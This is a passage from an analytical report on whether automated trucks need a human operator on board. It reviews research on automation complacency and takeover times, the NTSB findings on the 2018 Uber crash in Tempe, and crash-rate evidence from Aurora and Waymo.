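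For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at spotting the malfunctions it missed. This group included people whose routine was constantly poor, so it seems to matter how steadily a machine performs as well as how well it performs. A self-driving truck in commercial service would perform steadily and, hopefully, well.

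One result from the same work helps supporters of an operator requirement. When people had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so an operator with no other duties might do much better than critics expect. But the result is hard to apply directly to trucks, because malfunctions came often enough for the researchers to vary the routine's success rate every ten minutes, while a truck operator might wait a year for one.

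In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. A commercial licence and 20 years on the road would help an operator handle a truck in trouble, but would not guarantee that the operator was watching when the trouble began.

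An employer could keep an operator's other duties to a minimum. It is harder to stop bored people from finding something else to do.

### Drivers on real roads

Researchers have observed this in cars with driver assistance, where the driver still has to watch the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's (IIHS) *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In both, researchers lent people a car for a month and recorded what they did.

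The first study followed 29 drivers of a Volvo in three groups, because Volvo updated the software during the study. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the assistance on than off. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports an earlier Volvo study in which drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged over a month.

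The second study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), examined what happens when a car reminds people to pay attention. Fourteen people who had never used such a system drove a Tesla. If the sensors did not detect a slight turning force on the steering wheel, the car flashed a reminder, then sounded increasingly urgent alarms, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

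The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alarms fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them. Around the time of the reminders, they also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than at the start.

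The studies covered small groups of car owners with no employer checking on them, so a professional operator might do better. But they show how quickly habits can change, so a company that tested its operators' attention in their first week could get a misleadingly good result.

In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), people who supervised Tesla's more advanced "Full Self-Driving" system said they trusted it more as it performed well, but some became more cautious after it behaved unexpectedly. If the same is true of trucks, operators would be most alert in the trucks that make the most mistakes.

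*The Influence of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Fatigue Development* (2025), the most direct evidence on fatigue from trucking, measured long-haul truck drivers on real roads using eye tracking, response times and the drivers' own ratings of sleepiness. Drivers were less tired with driver assistance than without it, although research on car drivers had generally linked such systems to more drowsiness. Doing less work over a long day may leave a trucker fresher for an emergency.

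That result is a reason not to assume that automation always makes people sleepy. But these truckers were still responsible for driving, and a Level 4 truck would take over the rest of the task. A well-rested operator can also be distracted by a phone.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

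| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
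| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. This was the kind of undetected error that a person on board is supposed to catch. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

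Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had covered the same route 73 times with the system driving. According to the NTSB, she was not tired. Uber had trained its drivers on a closed course with motorized dummies that stepped into the road, and told them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel. It had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The crash came after only 19 minutes of continuous automated driving, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit cannot explain it. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

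Uber had a camera pointed at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. When they did, usually after someone had reported a problem, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in the passenger seat of each test car to make notes on a laptop. A simpler tablet let the driver take the notes, so Uber could put more cars on the road with the same staff. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including Cruise, used two people.

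Uber had also designed the car's braking partly around the driver. It disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two could interfere with each other. Uber's system waited a second before braking hard, partly to avoid stopping for false alarms and partly to let the driver act, but it did so without alerting the driver to the delay. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

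Engineers who count on a human backup may therefore leave out an automatic safeguard, which raises *F*, the number of errors that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. The danger is smaller for a truck that already operates with an empty cab in Texas, because its designers cannot count on a human backup.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Fortune (2019) reported that a county attorney had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. According to Fox News, Vasquez's lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the show played. If so, a work task was competing with the road for her attention, the condition under which laboratory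 studies find complacency.

Supporters of an operator requirement can reasonably argue that Tempe shows the need for better supervision. A company that checked its videos every week might have caught or deterred Vasquez. But the California bills did not require a camera or anyone to check the footage.

### Which remedies have measured effects?

After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car and installed a camera that chimed and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours per shift to four, with a required break after two. The NTSB said that the second person and the camera began to address the problem, but it gave no measurements of their effect. By then Uber had limited its public-road testing to a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour, so a good record there would not have proved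 much.

Gaze cameras are harder to fool than Tesla's steering-wheel sensor, which a quick nudge of the wheel can satisfy. They can detect whether a person is looking at the road, but not whether the person understands what is there, and they may miss other problems. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) presents a system that uses driver and vehicle data to score a safety driver's attention, but it does not cover fatigue or drowsiness.

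The Tesla study showed that reminders change behaviour, but people may learn to satisfy the device without paying attention. Railways had this problem long before cars did. Many trains require drivers to press a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) cites studies in which this response became so automatic that drivers could keep it up even when their vigilance had declined. Similarly, Bainbridge noticed that plant operators who had to keep a log could write down numbers without registering what they were.

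**Shorter spells of watching** have better support. Mackworth found that people detected more signals when they worked for shorter periods, took breaks or received feedback on their performance. A clock test can't establish the right limit for a truck, but even Uber's four-hour limit would be expensive, because covering the 11 hours that one trucker may now drive would take almost three operators.

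**A second person** could take turns with the driver, so that each watches for a short spell without the truck having to stop. The NTSB thought that a second person could also spot hazards and remind the driver to keep watching. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams, like individuals, can go along with a machine's mistakes, and two people may each assume that the other is watching. At the earlier estimate of 90 cents a mile for labour, a second wage would probably make an automated truck more expensive to run than an ordinary one.

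Handing control back to the operator at intervals may be the most promising remedy. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates how people supervise machines, treats its benefit as well established by experiments. A truck operator might drive for ten minutes in every hour, as well as on local roads at each end of the trip. This would also keep the operator's skills fresh, which cameras and breaks cannot do. However, a person would be driving for part of every trip, with the usual human errors, and each change of control could cause confusion.

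**Messages about the traffic** are a milder way to keep someone involved. The study *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* recorded drivers' brain activity and found signs of a benefit in partially automated driving. The evidence is early, and messages that repeat for months could become as easy to ignore as any other alert.

A company could make errors less rare by staging a small mistake from time to time and checking whether the operator responds. The flight-simulator experiment suggests this could work, because people whose automation varied in quality caught more of its failures. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, since operators would stop trusting it. On a highway, an operator who distrusts the truck might grab the wheel when nothing is wrong, and a staged error could itself cause a crash.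 A harmless test, such as asking the operator to identify a vehicle ahead, avoids both problems but checks only whether the person is awake and looking.

Bainbridge preferred to avoid the problem where possible. She argued that a machine should shut a process down automatically if doing so was simple and cheap, and that only an automatic response would be fast enough for a failure that could do its damage within seconds. Level 4 trucks already follow the first part of this advice by pulling over when they detect a fault. For errors that the trucks don't detect, she suggested more modestly that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Aurora's laptop display, which shows a co-pilot what the truck has detected, is a step in that direction, but someone has to look away from the road to read it.

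### How to find out for trucks

Researchers don't know what share of a truck's errors professional operators catch after months in one that rarely makes mistakes. Waiting for real errors to find out would take too long. To distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 40 dangerous errors in each of the two groups they compared. If the trucks made one such error per million miles, each group would have to drive 40 million miles.

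A study on a closed track or in a realistic simulator would be quicker. Licensed truckers could supervise an automated truck through full shifts for several weeks. Then, without warning, the truck would fail to slow for a stopped car or begin to drift towards a barrier. Operators would start to expect the error after one or two tests, so the study would need at least 40 of them per group. One group might only watch, while another drove for ten minutes in every hour. Staging the error in the first hour for some people and the eighth for others would show how quickly attention fades.

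The researchers would also have to count unnecessary interventions that could have caused a crash, because otherwise a nervous operator who often grabbed the wheel needlessly would appear excellent.

Existing test fleets could provide some of the evidence sooner. Aurora and Kodiak must use safety drivers in California until they qualify for driverless testing, and Aurora already monitors its drivers for distraction. Records of where those drivers looked, by hour of the shift and month on the job, would show whether professionals keep watching once they are used to the truck. The DMV could request these records along with the crash and takeover reports it already collects.

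## Can a person take control in time?

When a self-driving truck makes a mistake, even an operator who is watching has to work out what is wrong and correct it before the truck hits something. At 65 miles per hour, the truck travels about 29 metres every second.

### From noticing to steady control

Suppose the truck fails to slow for a car that has stopped in its lane. The operator has to go through several steps:

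1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Look at the right part of the road.
3. Understand that the truck isn't going to brake by itself.
4. Choose between braking and steering.
5. Move to the controls and act.
6. Steady the truck afterwards.

The steps can overlap. An operator who is already looking at the stopped car goes almost straight to step 3, while a startled one may grab the wheel before understanding what is happening.

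Researchers usually stop timing at step 5. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, define takeover time as the interval between a warning, or the event itself if there is no warning, and the person's first braking, steering or button press. Several of the experiments they reviewed counted a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal as the first action, at which point the vehicle has barely begun to respond.

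Hands on the wheel are an even weaker sign of control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that the time people take to get ready at the controls varies little between situations, possibly because getting ready is mostly a reflex. That time is therefore weak evidence of whether they have understood the problem.

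The simulator study *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* shows why the steps after the initial reaction matter. Its 30 participants took 3.12 seconds on average to react. The gap to the vehicle ahead and how that vehicle sped up or braked did not significantly change this time, but both affected how long participants then needed to get the car under control.

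### Early warnings, late warnings and silent failures

An **early warning** comes while the system can still drive safely, for instance before a planned exit. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested this kind of unhurried handover in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), with 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, both with and without a second task. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The researchers urged designers to plan for that whole range instead of the average.

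A truck at 65 miles per hour travels nearly half a mile in 25.7 seconds. That is harmless if the truck keeps driving itself until the operator is ready, so handing over control for the local roads at the end of a trip should not be difficult.

A late warning leaves the driver only seconds to take control. Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, most of whom faced situations of high or medium urgency. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. People took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time before the crash or the system's limit, so a long takeover time often reflects only a lack of urgency. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Age made no consistent difference, which is reassuring because many of the best-paid truck drivers are older.

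The averages overstate how well people performed because they leave out the worst failures. People who did not react at all had no reaction time to record.

Late warnings matter most in Level 3 cars, because a Level 4 truck does not rely on anyone to answer them.

In a **silent failure**, the system makes a mistake without detecting it, so nothing alerts the person. This is the case that matters for a Level 4 truck, but researchers have tested it far less than failures with a warning. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from experiments without one. Much of the research concerns Level 3 cars, whose makers need to know how early to sound the alarm. Liang and colleagues found recommendations of between 5 and 15 seconds of warning. No one can set the time budget for a silent failure, which runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the crash.

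People who get no warning also take control more slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that a warning shortened takeover time by 0.58 seconds on average in experiments that directly compared takeovers with and without one. Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies and associates alerts with a 64.7% shorter takeover time, a much larger effect.

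### How far the truck travels

The federal brake standard for heavy trucks, FMVSS 121, requires most new tractors to stop within 250 feet from 60 miles per hour in a loaded test. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a truck that just met the standard would need about 293 feet, or 90 metres, to stop from 65 miles per hour. A wet road or worn brakes would lengthen that distance.

Professional drivers can start braking or steering quickly. On a German test track, 20 truckers riding in an automated truck touched the pedals or turned the wheel an average of 1.1 seconds after an alarm. They had practised with the alarms and had no obstacle to avoid.

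People who have been doing something else are among the slowest to take control. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment that the German vehicle inspection company ran with Dresden University of Technology. Participants read or answered emails while a car appeared to drive itself. After a clear warning, they took an average of 5.1 seconds just to put their hands on the wheel.

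| Takeover | Time before the person acts | Distance covered in that time | Distance including braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (truckers who had practised) | 1.1 seconds | 30 metres | 120 metres |
| Typical (mean in Zhang and colleagues) | 2.7 seconds | 80 metres | 170 metres |
| Slow (DEKRA participants) | 5.1 seconds | 150 metres | 240 metres |

Suppose a stopped car comes into view 120 metres ahead and the truck does not react. With the short takeover, the truck stops just in time. With the typical one, it hits the car at about 48 miles per hour. With the slow one, it hits the car at full speed before the operator brakes.

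The typical operator counts as a failure in the catch rate because the crash still happens, even though they have removed nearly half of the truck's energy, which could save a life.

### Looking at the road and still crashing

Some of the best evidence on silent failures comes from a Swedish test-track study, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021). It analysed 76 people who spent 30 minutes supervising a Volvo that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a safety driver in the back seat. The researchers had told participants that the system could miss objects in its lane, and if they looked away for too long, a message reminded them to watch.

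The Volvo followed another car at up to 43 miles per hour. The car in front then swerved aside to reveal either a garbage bag or a car-shaped balloon about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning, and 21 of the 76 participants hit the object.

All but one of the participants kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About half of those who crashed never began to steer, and a third never put a hand on the wheel. A rule requiring hands on the wheel did not help. Of the 30 people under that rule, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

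Most of those who crashed did not get past step 3. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, despite what the researchers had told them. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), an earlier paper on the same experiments, is named after this problem. A camera that checked the drivers' gaze would have detected little wrong in those last seconds.

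In Germany, TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) reports results for 36 people on a test track. After several uneventful laps, the car made one of three mistakes without warning. It drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted slowly into the opposite lane, or swerved to avoid an obstacle that did not exist. Depending on the mistake, 24% to 61% of people who only had to watch failed to take the right action in time, compared with 58% to 89% of people doing a task on a tablet.

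The later DEKRA experiment included a similar slow drift. Six participants took over late, but just in time to keep the car from leaving its lane completely, while 40 acted too late or not at all. The participants were allowed to read, so the result is little evidence of how an alert operator would respond, but it may indicate what would happen if an operator spent the trip reading.

Even people who respond tend to respond late. In the 2026 simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most people anticipated hazards when they drove manually. When they supervised hands-off automation, they made their first useful manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision.

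Truck drivers have the same difficulty. Käthner, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centred Development of SAE-2 Automation for Truck Driving*, tested 27 people with truck licences in a simulator. Each supervised an automated truck while playing a game on a tablet, and the automation sometimes failed without warning. Some missed the emergency entirely, and others had trouble taking back control, even though the researchers had told them the automation might fail.

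Käthner and colleagues concluded that most of the collisions would not have happened if the drivers had been unable to turn their heads away from the road, so they built a head-tracking monitor. The monitor should help distracted truckers, but the Swedish results suggest it would miss drivers who see a hazard and wait for the truck to deal with it.

### When the takeover causes the crash

An operator can also cause a crash that the truck would have avoided (*I* in the earlier formula), for example by panicking. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people under time pressure responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard. In a loaded truck, a hard swerve can cause a rollover or a jackknife, in which the trailer swings round towards the cab.

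Steering may also be the first thing people try. In the Swedish test, all 55 people who avoided the object steered, and only 6 also braked. The track had no other traffic. On a busy highway, the same manoeuvre in an 80,000-pound truck could push a car off the road.

Operators can also override a truck when it is right. Suppose it moves left to avoid a piece of tyre that its sensors have detected but the operator has not seen. The manoeuvre looks like a malfunction, and an operator who pulls the wheel back steers into the debris. The participants in Dresden whose car swerved to avoid an imaginary obstacle had just as little time to decide whether the car was wrong, and in their case it was.

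Another danger is confusion over who is driving. Tapping the brake in an Aurora truck immediately gives the operator control, but the operator might wrongly assume that the truck is still steering.

In the Dresden study, people in both groups took over successfully when the car gave a warning for no reason. This is somewhat reassuring, but little can go wrong in a needless takeover on a test track.

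In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, Weaver and DeLucia (2020) examined the quality as well as the timing of takeovers in 51 experiments. People performed worse if they had been doing something else, particularly a task that made the same demands as driving. Giving them extra information during the takeover did not help. There was only weak evidence that people performed worse when they had less time to take over, although Liang and colleagues take a firmer view and warn that having little time leads to overreaction.

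Liang and colleagues also compared recommended time budgets with the takeover times behind them. People took 2.65 seconds on average to act, and the recommendations allowed another 6 seconds to deal with the situation. Someone who touches the brake 2.65 seconds into a three-second emergency has technically taken over in time, but can do almost nothing in the remaining 0.35 seconds.

### How close the experiments come to the job

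Nearly all the studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, which examines how long people take to stabilise a vehicle after taking over, points out that some critical situations would never be safe to stage in the real world. But people in a simulator may misjudge their speed, and they know they can't get hurt.

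The participants in takeover studies are often unlike truckers. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) recruited 41 people from a local university to study the first seconds after a handover. Their average age was 23, and they had been driving for less than four years.

Experience and training might make professional operators better than these volunteers. The real danger on a highway could also make people act faster. Liang and colleagues cite an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the mean in Zhang's review. However, a list of takeovers leaves out the times someone should have taken over and did not.

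Other features of the experiments make people seem better at taking control than they would be at work. Sessions often last less than an hour, while a trucker may drive for 11 hours in a day. Many experiments also test the same person repeatedly, and Zhang and colleagues found that people were one second faster the second time. An operator might not face a dangerous error until after a year of uneventful trips, when their attention has had far longer to fade.

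### What catch rate is plausible?

People who were watching caught 39% to 76% of the errors in Dresden and 72% in Sweden. People with something else to do caught 11% to 42% in Dresden and about 13% in the DEKRA experiment. It is therefore reasonable to expect a truck operator to catch about 10% to 75% of errors, with the lower half of that range more likely if the company doesn't supervise its operators.

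The safety driver in the Tempe crash looked down for about a third of the time. If an operator did the same, and performed like the Dresden watchers while watching and like the tablet users while looking away, the catch rate would be between 30% and 65%. That range may be too high, because the volunteers had been in the car for only a few laps, while an operator would spend months in the truck.

The earlier examples assumed catch rates of a half for the poor truck and a fifth for the better one. Both are within the range, so these experiments can't show which is closer to the truth.

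A single figure for all errors would also hide the difference between sudden mistakes and the slow, obvious emergencies that a person handles best.

The trial outlined earlier, in which truckers face one staged error after weeks of uneventful driving, would narrow the range more if researchers also varied how long the truckers had to respond. One group might have three seconds before a collision and another eight. The researchers could use a loaded truck and a soft target on a closed track, and count a success only when the operator avoided the target and steadied the truck. If half of a group of 40 succeeded, the true catch rate would probably be between 35% and 65%.

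The same trial should include correct manoeuvres that look wrong, to see how often operators interfere. Forty people would be too few to measure this reliably, because even if none of them interfered harmfully, the true rate could be as high as 7% per manoeuvre. At that rate, the operator of a truck that made 100 such manoeuvres in a million miles might interfere harmfully seven times, whereas the operator in the poor truck prevented only five crashes over the same distance. Not every interference would end in a crash, but researchers would need the records of whole test fleets to find out how many do.

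## What crash records show with and without a person on board

Experiments with staged errors can measure how often people catch a truck's mistakes, but finding out how often the truck makes them requires driving in real traffic. Companies have begun collecting that data on highways, although many of the trucks they call driverless have had someone in the cab.

### Aurora's driverless miles

Aurora probably has the longest record of driverless trucking on American highways. Aurora (2026) reported nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, about as far as one long-haul trucker drives in four years.

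Aurora started the service in April 2025 with nobody at the wheel, though an observer rode in the back on some trips. In May it moved the observer into the driver's seat. Urmson (2025) wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for this because of "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Urmson said that Aurora did not need the observer for safety but had respected PACCAR's request.

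Accounts differ slightly on what the observer could do. Urmson wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that the truck would pull itself over if necessary. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed. Both may be true, since a person sitting behind working pedals can press them even if the job doesn't include driving. If no observer ever intervened, the record reflects the automated system alone. Aurora could settle the question by publishing every instance of an observer touching the controls.

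On 22 July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, built by International, that run without an observer. A roadside assistance specialist may ride in the back on longer routes to help with problems such as a burst tyre, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). A week later Aurora had 25 trucks operating, only "a handful" of them the new model, but it expected to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported that PACCAR still had no plans to take people out of its automated trucks, and that Volvo intended to start running its own without drivers in early 2027.

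The count of 440,000 miles ended three weeks before the launch of the new trucks, so Aurora probably drove most of those miles with an observer in the front seat. Those miles are good evidence about an empty cab only if the observers really did nothing.

Other developers' records are even harder to apply to highways. Kodiak, for instance, began its driverless service hauling sand on private Texas oilfield roads, which have far less traffic.

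Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but the reports do not include each fleet's mileage, so they cannot be used alone to calculate crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the kinds of crashes that driverless vehicles and human drivers have. This comparison does not require mileage, but it cannot show which group crashes less often.

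### What a clean record can prove

If a fleet's true rate is *r* fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is *e*^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

To use this rule, we need to know how often ordinary trucks have fatal crashes. The Assembly Committee on Transportation quoted a federal count of 4,998 large trucks and buses in fatal crashes in 2020. Those vehicles drove a little over 300 billion miles that year, so the rate was about 1.6 per 100 million miles, or one every 60 million miles. (The committee's analysis also gives a much lower death rate, but that figure divides truck and bus deaths by the miles of all motor vehicles, including cars.)

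| Miles without a fatal crash | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Compared with ordinary trucks and buses |
|---|---|---|
| 440,000 (Aurora's total to June 2026) | 680 | More than 400 times as high |
| 1 million (California's required test miles) | 300 | About 190 times as high |
| 190 million | 1.6 | About the same |

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, made the argument well known. They calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The California committee cited the study in 2023 as a reason to doubt that anyone would soon know whether automated vehicles were safer.

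A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would cover 190 million miles in just under five years. But even if the trucks were twice as safe as ordinary ones, the fleet would have only about a one in five chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Many of those crashes would be someone else's fault. In practice, regulators would have to compare crash rates instead of waiting for a perfect record.

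Injury crashes are more useful because they are more common. The committee's figures include 108,000 injury crashes involving large trucks or buses in 2020, roughly one every three million miles. About nine million miles without one would be enough to show that an automated truck did no worse, and the same 200 trucks could drive that far in under three months. But highways have fewer crashes per mile than most other roads, so a fair test of highway trucks would need a stricter benchmark and more miles.

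Even 440,000 miles can be enough to rule out a very bad system. In the earlier example, the poor truck made ten dangerous errors per million miles and the better truck made one. If Aurora's trucks caused no crashes in those 440,000 miles, and no observer prevented one, the poor truck would have only about a 1% chance of such a record, compared with 64% for the better truck. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now see about a 2% chance of having the poor truck, well below the one in six at which the operator became worth requiring.

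A truck with an error rate in between is harder to judge, because one that made three dangerous errors per million miles would still have a clean record over Aurora's distance about a quarter of the time.

All these calculations assume that future driving will resemble the miles already driven. New software can fix an old fault or introduce another, and a truck's record in dry weather is little evidence of how it would handle fog.

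### Waymo's record in cities

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles without a driver to be properly compared with human drivers. In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues found that the first million miles included no reported injuries and two collisions serious enough that police filed a report and a vehicle needed towing. That was encouraging, but by the 3/*n* rule, the true rate at which the cars were involved in injury crashes could still have been as high as three per million miles.

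*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the newest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its cars' crash rates for eleven types of crash with human rates drawn from police reports and state mileage figures. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

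An independent study by IIHS, the insurers' research group, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. The study compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four cities. It included only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, because Waymo has to report even minor scrapes that most drivers would not. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes.

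Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) notes that differences in which crashes people report to the police may explain part of the gap.

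Insurance claims provide a check independent of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, so Waymo's advantage did not come from comparing new cars with old ones.

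Together, these studies are strong evidence that an automated vehicle with nobody on board to correct it can be safer than human drivers in a city. They count against the idea that every automated vehicle needs a human backup, but the mandate debate is mostly about 80,000-pound trucks on highways.

### What carries over to highway trucks

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period IIHS studied, and the researchers left freeways out of the comparison, according to Auto Service World. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and the results on freeways have been much less reassuring.

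In spring 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. A filing with NHTSA describes six incidents in Phoenix in April and one in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when seven cars entered lanes where crews were working, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The system could miss a work zone, or prioritize another hazard, and continue at freeway speed. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July.

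On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in California, calling their operation there an imminent hazard (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

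These were the kind of silent failures a person on board is supposed to catch. An attentive driver would probably have recognised the cones and slowed down. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists on board, which the DMV's order allows.

The incidents also show that crash rates can miss dangerous behavior. Waymo said that the November encounters on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so a crash count would omit them, even though the cars had put road workers in danger. And when every vehicle runs the same software, one mistake can recur across the fleet on the same night, a risk that a long clean record in ordinary traffic does little to reveal.

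Some of Waymo's advantages should still help trucks. IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. But a heavy truck has much less room for error. Waymo's largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and freeways have almost no intersections. Software from another company, trained on a different vehicle, can also have different faults.

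For 63% of the large trucks in fatal crashes in 2020, the critical event was something in the truck's lane or coming into it, such as another vehicle or a pedestrian. For another 23%, it was the truck's own movement or a loss of control. An automated truck that reacts faster than a human driver might avoid some of the crashes in the first group, but neither could avoid every car that cuts in too close.

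Simpler technology could also prevent some of those crashes. California's committee cited a 2022 federal study in which automatic emergency braking reduced injury crashes by 54%. The fairest comparison for a new self-driving truck is therefore a new human-driven truck with emergency braking, rather than the average truck on the road.

### Evidence on supervision itself

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, published by Waymo in 2020 (Schwall et al.), provides evidence of what a supervisor adds to an automated vehicle, which comparing Waymo with ordinary drivers does not show. It covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise.

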